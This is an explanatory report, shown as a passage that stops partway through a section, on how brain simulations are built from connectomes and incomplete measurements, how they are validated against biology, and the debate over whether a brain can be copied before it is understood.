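# Simulating the brain from incomplete knowledge: how models are built, how they are tested against biology, and what the tests can show

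## What a brain simulation contains and what has not been measured

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how the electrical activity of all or part of a nervous system changes from moment to moment. Researchers have built such programs for the roundworm *C. elegans*, for the fruit fly *Drosophila*, for pieces of mouse and rat cortex and, in very simplified form, for networks with as many cells as a human brain. Neuroscientists want a brain they can take apart and rerun at will, and clinicians see simulation as a quick way to try out treatments. But nobody has measured most of the numbers such a program needs.

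### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A nervous system consists of neurons, which carry electrical signals, and glia, which surround and support them. Every neuron has a small voltage across its membrane, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels along a fibre (the axon) to other cells. Vertebrate neurons mostly signal this way. Few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes, and the rest signal with smoothly varying voltages.

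Axons meet other cells at synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Charged atoms flow through these channels and raise the cell's voltage (excitation) or lower it (inhibition), depending on the neurotransmitter and the receptor it binds to. Many synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and this plasticity underlies much of learning.

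Neurons also signal in two other ways. Some are connected by gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly from cell to cell. Neurons also release neuromodulators, including dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides (a large family of small protein-like molecules), which can diffuse well beyond any one synapse and change how whole groups of cells respond.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, image it with an electron microscope in layers a few nanometres to tens of nanometres thick, and trace each cell from one layer to the next. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

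### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Turning a map into a simulation takes an equation for each cell. One of the simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied to nearly every neuron in a fly's brain:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage and dv/dt is its rate of change. V_rest is the voltage of an undisturbed cell, −52 millivolts (mV). T is the time constant, which sets how slowly the cell responds. It equals the membrane's capacitance times its resistance, 2 µF/cm² × 10 kΩ·cm², or 20 milliseconds (ms). The input from other neurons is g. Shiu and colleagues call g a conductance, but it behaves as a voltage in their equation and can be read as the number of millivolts by which the input would raise the cell above rest if it stayed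 constant. The term −(v − V_rest) is the leak. The further the voltage rises above rest, the faster the leak lowers it.

Two rules complete the model. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, and v drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 ms later by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells, rising if the synapses are excitatory and falling if they are inhibitory. This change then fades with a time constant of 5 ms.

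Take a neuron at rest that receives 73 excitatory synapses, each carrying 100 spikes a second, evenly spread in time. That makes 7,300 arrivals a second. Each adds 0.275 mV and lasts about 0.005 seconds, so g settles near 7,300 × 0.275 × 0.005, or 10 mV. With g steady at 10, the equation has the solution

v(t) = −52 + 10 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

with t in milliseconds. After 10 ms the voltage stands at −48.1 mV, and after 20 ms at −45.7. It crosses −45 at 24.1 ms and the neuron fires. Adding the 2.2 ms pause gives one spike every 26.3 ms, or about 38 a second.

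If the effect of each synapse drops from 0.275 to 0.19 mV, the same 73 synapses bring g to only 6.9 mV. The neuron needs 7 mV to reach its threshold of −45 mV, so it comes close but never fires. This result depends on reducing one number by less than a third, and Shiu and colleagues did not measure that number. They left it as a free parameter and chose one value for the whole brain.

### What the connectome supplies and what it leaves out

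A connectome supplies numbers like the 73 in that example. It lists each neuron's partners and the number of synapses between each pair of cells. It also gives the shape of every cell, but the integrate-and-fire model leaves out shape and treats each neuron as a single point. Nearly everything else the simulation needs has to come from other experiments or from assumption.

A synapse's strength depends on how much transmitter it releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has there. Electron micrographs show very little of either, so modellers commonly use the number of synapses between two neurons as a proxy for strength. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits is also uncertain. Software can predict from the images which transmitter a neuron uses, but the same transmitter may excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptor. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine,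 dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline) as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. This treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary transmitters, although they act mostly as neuromodulators.

A neuron's threshold, time constant and firing pattern depend on its ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. Neurons differ in which channels they have and where. A connectome doesn't show these channels, and the fly model gives all its neurons the same constants. It also sets every neuron's spontaneous firing to zero, although real brains are never silent. As a result, a neuron that normally inhibits another by firing steadily has no effect in the model, because nothing is driving it. Shiu and colleagues therefore expect their model to do badly on circuits with a lot of steady inhibition.

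They expect the same of circuits that rely on neuromodulators. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field, and Philip Shiu is one of its five authors. It cites 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor that biologists have matched in the worm, which has 300 neurons, but it found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. This is a serious gap because experiments in the same animal have shown signals travelling between neurons along routes that the wiring would not predict.

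The remaining gaps may be just as important. Electron microscopy often misses gap junctions. A map of a dead brain records each synapse at one moment, so it doesn't show the rule by which the synapse changes with experience. Glia appear in the images, but hardly any models include them. Zanichelli and colleagues regard which of these details a faithful model needs as an open, empirical question.

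A connectome also comes from one animal, usually not one of those whose activity was recorded. Even in the worm, whose nervous system is known for its uniformity, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two individuals of the same age and sex.

### How much of each brain researchers have mapped and recorded

Recordings of living brains could fill some of these gaps. The main method for recording large numbers of cells is calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does during activity, and film the glow. The calcium signal is slow, so individual spikes blur together in many neurons. Electrodes detect every spike, but only in nearby cells.

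The table shows the state of both efforts. Most of its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the data on the fly's wiring are current as of 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half, at 1.7 readings a second |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished as of 2025 | About 80 percent coverage, at about 1 reading a second |
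| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,700 with the nerve cord | Whole central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain | Up to a million, about 1 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Up to about 100, during surgery |

As of September 2025, no one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single cells resolved. Recordings of the zebrafish larva come closest because it is transparent, but they take one reading a second, which is about a hundred times too slow for its fastest neurons, and the fish's head is fixed in place. In the fly, air-filled tubes running through the brain scatter light. One method images about 90 percent of the fly brain's volume a hundred times a second but cannot distinguish individual cells. Another resolves single cells, but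 only in the top third of the brain.

People have checked and corrected only a small fraction of the neurons in the mammalian maps. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of its axons. In the human sample, they had fully corrected 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. Recording is more tightly limited than mapping, because a microscope can image a dead brain for as long as necessary, while scattered light in a living mouse restricts cell-by-cell imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 mm of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that would record all 70 million neurons of a mouse at useful speeds.

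In 2026, connectome mapping advanced most in the fly. In June, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of the brain and nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) of a single adult fly, with about 160,000 neurons. The team next plans to add information about neuropeptides, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. In September, a second group published a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome so far. Researchers can now compare it with the female brain mapped in 2024. Larval zebrafish are among the next targets, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

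Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, believe that their male map includes essentially every neuron that could be traced, but its connections are less complete. Their software detected 312 million sites on the receiving side of synapses, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, meaning that about 18 percent of its detections are false and it misses about 19 percent of the real sites. Only 40.1 percent of the detected connections have both ends assigned to a proofread neuron. Of the sending ends, 94 percent are assigned, but the receiving ends tend to sit on fragments that nobody has yet joined to a cell. This probably explains why *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) gives the same map roughly 125 million connections, which is 40.1 percent of 312 million.

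Berg and colleagues' map is good by the standards of the field, at least as complete as earlier fly maps. But a modeller who feeds these counts into an equation like the one above assumes that the synapses lost in tracing are spread fairly evenly across connections. If one type of cell has thinner branches than another and loses more of its synapses, its inputs in the model will be too weak.

Leong describes how, within days of the map's release, programmers had wired it up to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. The map contains no thresholds or time constants, so any values the simulators use for them did not come from the connectome. It is easy to get a mapped brain to run, but much harder to know whether the resulting simulation resembles the fly.

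### Simulation and emulation

People in the field often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues separate them, following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation, in this narrower sense, produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some stated level of detail. (Where nothing turns on the contrast, "simulation" remains the general word for any computer model of a brain.)

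Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It learns the writer's style and opinions, and may be very convincing on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it, so a great many different systems could have produced the same pages, and more training on those pages doesn't solve this problem.

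To make the distinction usable, Zanichelli and colleagues set criteria for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have for them to call it an emulation. The third column below lists these criteria, the second gives the opposite end of their scale, and the last shows how the fly model of Shiu and colleagues compares.

| Property | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Fly model |
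|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Proofread brain connectome |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body's | Roughly the whole brain's |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including glia | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
| Detail within a neuron | None given | Several compartments per cell | A single point |
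| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for spikes |

The fly model includes about 127,400 of the brain's 140,000 neurons, or 91 percent, just above the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain". It arguably meets the standard for an emulation on wiring but falls short on the other six rows. Zanichelli and colleagues rated many models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

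The definition of emulation lets the modeller choose the level of detail, but the table sets a minimum that includes features (compartments within neurons, microsecond timing) nobody has shown to be necessary. If a fly's behaviour turned out to depend only on spikes and synapse counts, a point-neuron model could reproduce the real causes at that level and still fall short of the minimum. So the table is better read as a cautious guess about which details will matter. Meeting the minimum wouldn't show that a model is faithful either, because the model could have all seven features with the wrong numbers for each. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be scored by comparing a model's predictions with a living brain.

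### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two checks that apply to any of these models. Verification means checking that the program computes its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the model agrees with the real brain. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Zanichelli and colleagues call for better "verification frameworks" when they mean comparisons with behaviour and with experiments on living circuits, which this report calls validation.

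The neuron in the worked example shows the difference. Solving the equation by hand gives a first spike at 24.1 ms. If a program with the same constants gives 30 ms, it has a bug or its time steps are too coarse. This check requires no measurements from a fly. But a program that correctly gives 24.1 ms can still be wrong about when the corresponding cell in a fly fires, or whether it fires at all. Finding that out requires observing the cell with an electrode or a microscope.

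Modellers use recordings both to set a model's missing parameter values and to test the result. A recording that helped set the parameters is weak evidence that the model is right, so modellers hold back some of their scarce data for testing, which leaves less for setting the parameters. Even the largest recordings so far would leave about 99 percent of the neurons in a model of the whole mouse brain without any direct check.

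## Whether a brain can be simulated before it is understood

Someone could measure every firing threshold and synaptic strength in a fly's brain and still not understand how the fly recognises food. Researchers disagree about whether a simulation needs that kind of understanding. Some think that accurate parts, correctly connected, will behave like a brain whether or not anyone can explain why. Others reply that if you don't know what a circuit is for, you can't tell which parts to include or whether the resulting simulation is any good.

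### The case for copying the parts

The best-known case for copying is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They argue that an emulation needs a database of the relevant low-level facts about a brain, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Explaining why a piece of cortex is organised as it is is a logically separate task. They think scientists could learn everything about the parts and their interactions without gaining any insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

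Their formal definition makes this more exact. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, meaning every voltage, synaptic strength and anything else that matters. Let I be its inputs and O its outputs. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that updates the state, and g picks out the part of the state that leaves the brain, such as commands to muscles. A second system with rules F and G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. To run an emulation you need a starting state, f and g, and the equations include no theory of what the states mean.

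For example, some neuroscientists suspect that synchronised oscillations bind the features of an object, such as its colour and shape, into one percept. If they are right, and the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the oscillations even if the programmer has never heard of the theory.

The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

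The case for simulating a brain before understanding it rests on several stated assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must have no effect on behaviour. Simulating the brain and some of the body must be enough. The most disputed assumptions are that the brain can be simulated at some level of detail without modelling everything below it (scale separation), that the components at that level can be understood well enough to simulate (component tractability), and that a practical computer could run the simulation (simulation tractability).

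A brain has scale separation if there is some level of detail, between the atom and the whole brain, below which events affect the higher levels only through a few summary quantities. Computers have scale separation, so you can reproduce a calculator's sums by simulating its logic operations and ignoring the electrons in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without also simulating the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like a turbulent fluid in this respect. They mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. These results are a reason to model neurons individually rather than in groups, but they don't show that a model has to go below the level of the cell.

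Component tractability means that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating the parts' properties from images "the hardest and currently least understood issue". Scientists still face this problem with the fly, because they have a nearly complete map of its wiring but have measured hardly any of its neurons' thresholds.

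Simulation tractability means that the model can run on a computer someone could actually build. This depends heavily on where the scale separation lies. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels and chemical concentrations in each compartment of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would require about 10^18 operations a second for spiking neurons, 10^22 with ion channels and 10^25 with the chemistry. The range most participants thought plausible therefore covers a ten-million-fold difference in computing requirements. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include detail down to protein complexes.

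The roadmap also includes a ladder of success criteria:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
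| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The same kind of subjective experience as the original |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

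Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave the three versions of level 6 aside, since they are hard to test and partly philosophical. Levels 1 and 2 are only data. From level 3 up, the criteria concern what a brain does, so nobody can check them without knowing things like what sleep looks like in a recording or what a mouse normally learns. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation can't succeed without some functional understanding, both to recognise which data are relevant and to test the results. They claim only that the builders can do without a theory of the whole brain.

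### Markram's case for building early

Sandberg and Bostrom describe what a finished emulation would need. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to build detailed models of rodent brain tissue, argues that there's no reason to wait for complete data. He told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part One* that nobody knows how much one has to know before building a brain, and that one can begin without measuring everything.

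Markram describes his method as a cycle in Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Two*. Modellers collect whatever measurements exist and look for rules that connect them. They write a program that uses those rules to fill the gaps, then compare its output with measurements they had set aside. If the two agree, they add more biology. A mismatch means that either the data or the theory behind the rules is wrong, and it shows the modellers what to measure next. Markram says he finds the failures exciting for this reason.

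For example, a piece of cortex the size of a pinhead has about 55 types of neuron, which makes 55 × 55, or 3,025, possible kinds of connection. In some 40 years, neuroscientists had mapped around 20 of them. Markram's team worked out four rules from a few of these 20, checked the rules against the others and then predicted the rest, concluding that only about 2,000 of the 3,025 kinds can occur. Checking against unused data is the right procedure, but fewer than 20 cases had to support about 3,000 predictions. Those cases may also be atypical, since experimenters tend to start with the connections that are easiest to record.

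Modelling can guide measurement. *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* describes how researchers fitted a theoretical curve to voltage recordings from human cortical neurons and so predicted the cells' membrane capacitance, which helps determine how quickly a neuron responds. Direct measurements then confirmed the value. But this was only one property of one type of cell, and it was a property that researchers could measure.

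Theorists object that a model with so many adjustable numbers can fit anything. Markram answers that each number taken from biology has to lie within the range found in real brains, and that each restricts what the others can be. These limits help, but the ranges still leave a lot open. In the integrate-and-fire example above, a modest cut in the effect of each synapse silenced the neuron. If the measured range included both values, a modeller couldn't tell from it whether the cell fires at all. Eve Marder's work on a small circuit in crustaceans has shown that restrictions between parameters don't necessarily single out one answer either.

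### The case for understanding first

The Human Brain Project, a European programme with a planned budget of €1 billion that Markram helped to lead, made the disagreement public. In 2014, after it announced plans to cut back its experimental and cognitive neuroscience, more than 750 people signed a letter of protest to the European Commission. Much of the quarrel was about money and management, but Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, also had a scientific objection. They argued that large simulations make little sense unless they are constrained by data and test precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed connectome to work from and, more importantly in their view, no biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. Connectomes have improved a great deal since then, but better connectomes don't provide those hypotheses.

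Even someone who only wants to copy a brain needs a hypothesis, partly because every model leaves things out, and it's hard to choose what to leave out without some idea of what has to be preserved. Sandberg and Bostrom report a comparison of neuron models by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich that illustrates this. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the currents through ion channels, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of one cell's activity and reproduces 19 of the features of neural firing on Izhikevich's list. His own model reproduces 21 of them with 13 operations. The simplest integrate-and-fire model takes 5 operations but reproduces only 3 features. Izhikevich could discard nearly all the biophysics because he had worked out the mathematical structure behind the firing patterns and kept that. Without this understanding, a modeller would have to choose between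 using about 90 times as many operations and leaving out details without knowing which ones matter.

Modellers also need to know something about function to choose their tests. Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, complained that the largest models of the time showed no interesting perception, movement or thought, which made them hard to compare with much of what is known about the brain. Without behaviour, modellers have to compare patterns of activity, but models can produce some of these patterns without realistic details. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, points out that the Blue Brain team took encouragement from sparse firing and travelling waves in their simulated cortex, because living brains show both. But similar activity had appeared in earlier large models regardless of how realistic their components were. *A Brief History of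 Simulation Neuroscience* describes a model of 3,560 neurons that produced fast gamma oscillations, sleep spindles and epileptic bursts, although it lacked many cell types and had no synaptic plasticity. If a model can produce a rhythm without a given detail, the rhythm is no evidence that another model has that detail right.

Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The scientific case for brain simulations*, replied for the Human Brain Project, in which all ten took part. They think it's easy to confuse the simulator, which is a tool, with the model, which is a hypothesis. A simulator is software that can run many different models, and they compare it to the calculus that Newton developed to find out what orbits his law of gravity implied. A model is a particular set of equations with all the numbers filled in. They describe the first such models as "plausible skeleton models", starting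 points that experiments will correct. They also accept less detailed models, noting that point neurons reproduce recorded spikes very well when an experimenter injects current into a cell. They want simulators at several levels, from branching neurons to whole populations, so that researchers can pick the one that suits their question.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing hypotheses, since a fully specified model can be wrong. The comparison with Newton is less convincing. His theory had two short equations and one constant, so a failed prediction would have left few places to look for the mistake. When a network with thousands of uncertain numbers disagrees with a recording, the error could be in almost any of them. Newton also knew to compare predicted orbits with observed ones, and Einevoll and colleagues admit that neuroscientists have no equivalent. A model could be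 expected to match the time of every spike, the firing rate of each neuron, or just the average of a population. They say the choice depends partly on whether neurons carry information in their firing rates or in the precise timing of their spikes. That is a question about how brains work, so the critics seem to be right about the choice of tests.

### What copying a microprocessor shows

People have already copied one complicated information-processing system, the 6502 microprocessor, from pictures. The 6502 dates from the 1970s and was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the 6502's original paper designs are long gone.

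James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, recovered the circuit from the chip itself. They photographed its surface, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again. They traced the shapes in every layer from the two images, then worked out the wiring using simple geometric rules about which shapes overlap. They made eight errors in tracing more than 20,000 components, and corrected them along the way. They then ran the resulting list of 3,510 transistors and their connections on a fairly generic transistor simulator. They did not have to know which part of the chip does arithmetic at any step.

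In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated this simulation as if it were an animal. They had it start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and called these its behaviours. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience, whose results could be checked because engineers already know how the microprocessor works.

Jonas and Kording began by removing each transistor in turn. In 1,560 cases no game would start, and in 1,565 cases all three still did. The rest mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need at startup and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", as a neuroscientist might. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last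 pixel drawn, although these had no direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave brain-like rhythms but little insight into how information flowed. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions got some connections right, but in *Pitfall* it missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but even together these analyses did not explain how the chip works.

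Jonas and Kording ran only the start of the games because the simulator was too slow to play them, and they say that simpler tasks might have been more revealing. A better analysis might therefore have succeeded. Still, a perfect copy and unlimited data were not enough for them to understand the system. This counts against Markram's claim to Mackenzie that recreating the world we experience in a mathematical model would be definitive proof of having understood the brain. It supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that one can copy a system without understanding it.

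But it supports them only for systems whose parts follow known rules. The photographs supplied the wiring, but the rule for how a transistor behaves came from elsewhere. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, with three terminals, and the same inputs always give the same output. Jonas and Kording stress that neurons are partly random and vastly more complex, and that nobody can yet reconstruct each neuron's input–output rule along with its wiring. Many of the male fly's 11,710 types of neuron may share a rule, but if even a tenth had their own, a modeller would need more than a thousand rules, whereas James and colleagues needed one.

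The chip also has scale separation because its designers built its transistors to be either on or off, which makes small variations in voltage disappear at each step instead of adding up. Neurons were not designed, so we can't assume that the chemistry inside them is irrelevant to what they compute.

The removal experiment also shows how weak a test of behaviour can be. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors, 45 percent of the total, did not stop a game from starting, so a copy with a mistake in one of those transistors would have passed the same test.

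### Letting tests decide how much detail to keep

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, offer a way to choose the level of detail without a theory of the brain. They assume that human emulation will work and ask how its builders should spend a limited budget, since more compartments per neuron, shorter time steps and more precise numbers all cost money. They propose agreeing on a set of tests, defining fidelity as how closely the emulation's results match the original person's, and then looking for the model with the highest fidelity for the price.

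Some tests would compare spiking activity. Others would come from psychology, such as mazes, language tasks and the N-back test, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter N places earlier. The emulation should match the original brain's results, even poor ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Under Linssen and Koene's proposal, builders could test whether an emulation needs to include dopamine chemistry without knowing how dopamine affects memory. One common gene variant affects how the prefrontal cortex breaks dopamine down, and researchers have associated greater availability of dopamine there with better working memory. Builders could make one version of the emulation with this chemistry and one without, give both the N-back test, and compare their scores with those of the person being emulated. If the simpler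 version did just as well, they could leave the chemistry out, at least as far as working memory is concerned.

A detail can look irrelevant because nobody tested what it affects. Sandberg and Bostrom think working memory may rest on ongoing activity, while lasting memories require synapses to change. If so, an emulation whose synapses never changed might do well on the N-back test of working memory but remember nothing of it the next day. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard set of tests exists, and that even a comprehensive one would be necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that effects too small to notice separately can be large in combination, which makes it risky to test details one by one.

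When builders preserve and scan a brain, they also have to decide what to record before they can run these tests, which require a working emulation. They can always simplify a model that has too much detail, but if a test fails years later because the scan didn't capture the receptors at each synapse, they can't go back and record them.

### Which kind of understanding each side needs

"Understanding the brain" can mean knowing how its parts behave, knowing what its circuits do and how they do it, or knowing which details matter to the result. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

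Sandberg and Bostrom's approach requires knowing how the parts of a brain behave and which details matter. It also requires a description of what the brain does, since otherwise there would be nothing to test the simulation against. It doesn't require an explanation of how the circuits work, which is much harder to get than a description. For example, a researcher can record that a mouse learns a maze in ten trials without knowing how the mouse does it.

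The critics have shown that knowing how a circuit works makes it much easier to find the details that matter. But they haven't ruled out every other way of finding them, so copying a brain without that knowledge may still be possible. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, suggest building a reference model at the finest feasible resolution, then simplifying it step by step to see when its behaviour changes. This could work in principle, but the reference model has to be right to begin with, which takes even more knowledge of the parts. Nobody has such a model for any brain, so for now the critics have the stronger practical argument, and modellers have to decide what to include using whatever is known about function.

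Markram's cycle needs the least knowledge at the start because its purpose is to produce more. But it needs enough measurements to detect wrong guesses, and with 20 of 3,025 connections known, a wrong guess could easily be missed.

Attempts to model the worm suggest that the most pressing need is to know more about the brain's parts. The worm's wiring is mapped and simulating its 300 neurons takes little computing power, yet no model of it scores highly on all of Zanichelli and colleagues' measures.

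## How modellers fill in missing values

A modeller who has a connectome but few measurements of its cells can fill the gaps by giving every cell the same value, borrowing values from another species or cell type, working out general rules from a small sample, or training the unknown values until the model can perform a task. Most large models combine several of these methods.

### One value for every cell

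The simplest method is to use one set of constants for every neuron, as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly. The neurons in such a model differ only in their connections, so the modeller assumes that wiring matters much more than any other difference between cells.

Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) made the same assumption for the worm in their software, c302. It generates models of the worm's nervous system at several levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire point neurons to branching cells with ion channels. At each level, all the neurons share one set of constants and all the muscles share another. A synapse is inhibitory if the sending cell releases GABA, and excitatory otherwise. By default, a connection with 13 contacts in the connectome is 13 times as strong as a connection with one.

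As a demonstration, Gleeson and colleagues simulated 39 neurons involved in crawling forwards, together with the 96 muscle cells of the body wall. As a further simplification, they gave every connection the same strength, however many contacts it had. Waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

But the modellers put much of this in by hand. They injected rhythmic currents into the head muscles and into the first motor neuron on each side of the chain, and a steady current into the two command neurons that keep the worm moving forwards. They guessed which synapses excite and which inhibit. They also added an excitatory link between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for the worm's sense of its own bending. The network therefore only passed along a rhythm that the modellers supplied, with help from their other additions.

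The method fails when a circuit depends on differences between its cells, and nobody can tell from the wiring alone whether a given circuit depends on them.

### Borrowing from other species and cell types

c302 is part of OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project that began in 2011 and aims to simulate the whole worm in detail. Its members chose ion channels as their finest level of detail, partly because they hope to simulate the effects of drugs. As Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, explain, researchers had recorded the currents through only a small minority of the worm's channels. For the others, the project turned to related channels in other organisms. Volunteers copy the data points from published graphs, and a search algorithm finds the parameters of a Hodgkin–Huxley model that reproduce the curve.

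Modellers justify borrowing ion channel models from other animals by pointing out that most of the worm's channels have close relatives in vertebrates. But related channels may open at different voltages or speeds. Even with a perfect model of a channel, modellers would still need to know how many copies each neuron has and where they are. Modellers also borrow for the synapses in c302. Worm synapses transmit continuously, without needing a spike, and one of c302's two models of this comes from a circuit in the crustacean stomach.

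A value measured at one age may not hold at another, even within a species. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) modelled the cortex of two-week-old rats. They compared how quickly signals fade along the long upper branches of the model's neurons with published recordings. Signals faded over a characteristic distance of 174 micrometres in the model and 273 in the recordings. The recordings came from adult rats, which have thicker branches, and model cells given branches of adult thickness behaved much like the adult cells. Using the adult figure for a young rat would have overestimated the distance by more than half.

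As of September 2018, OpenWorm's nervous system could move a simulated body through a fluid or gel by driving its muscles, but nothing that happened to the body affected the neurons. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research", mainly because the ion-channel models weren't finished. Their next goal was to make the worm reverse when tapped, which would require signals to travel from the body to the brain. Other groups have since built models, including BAAIWorm, that give the worm a simulated body, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 such models could reproduce specific behaviours.

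Modellers can instead build each cell from measurements of its own currents, without borrowing values. *Biophysical modeling of C. elegans neurons* describes how researchers did this for two of the worm's roughly 300 neurons.

### Working out general rules from sparse samples

The Blue Brain Project relied mostly on Markram's method of working out rules from a modest sample and using them to predict the missing data. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, which he co-wrote, asks what "minimal, not maximal" data would be needed to reconstruct a brain.

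The model Markram and colleagues published in 2015 is the fullest test of this idea. It represents 0.29 mm³ of the cortex that processes touch on a young rat's hind limb, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses between them.

The team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. The team identified 55 shape types, leaving out two others known to exist in the deepest layer because their stains were too poor to trace. They also injected pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns. Combining shape and firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron.

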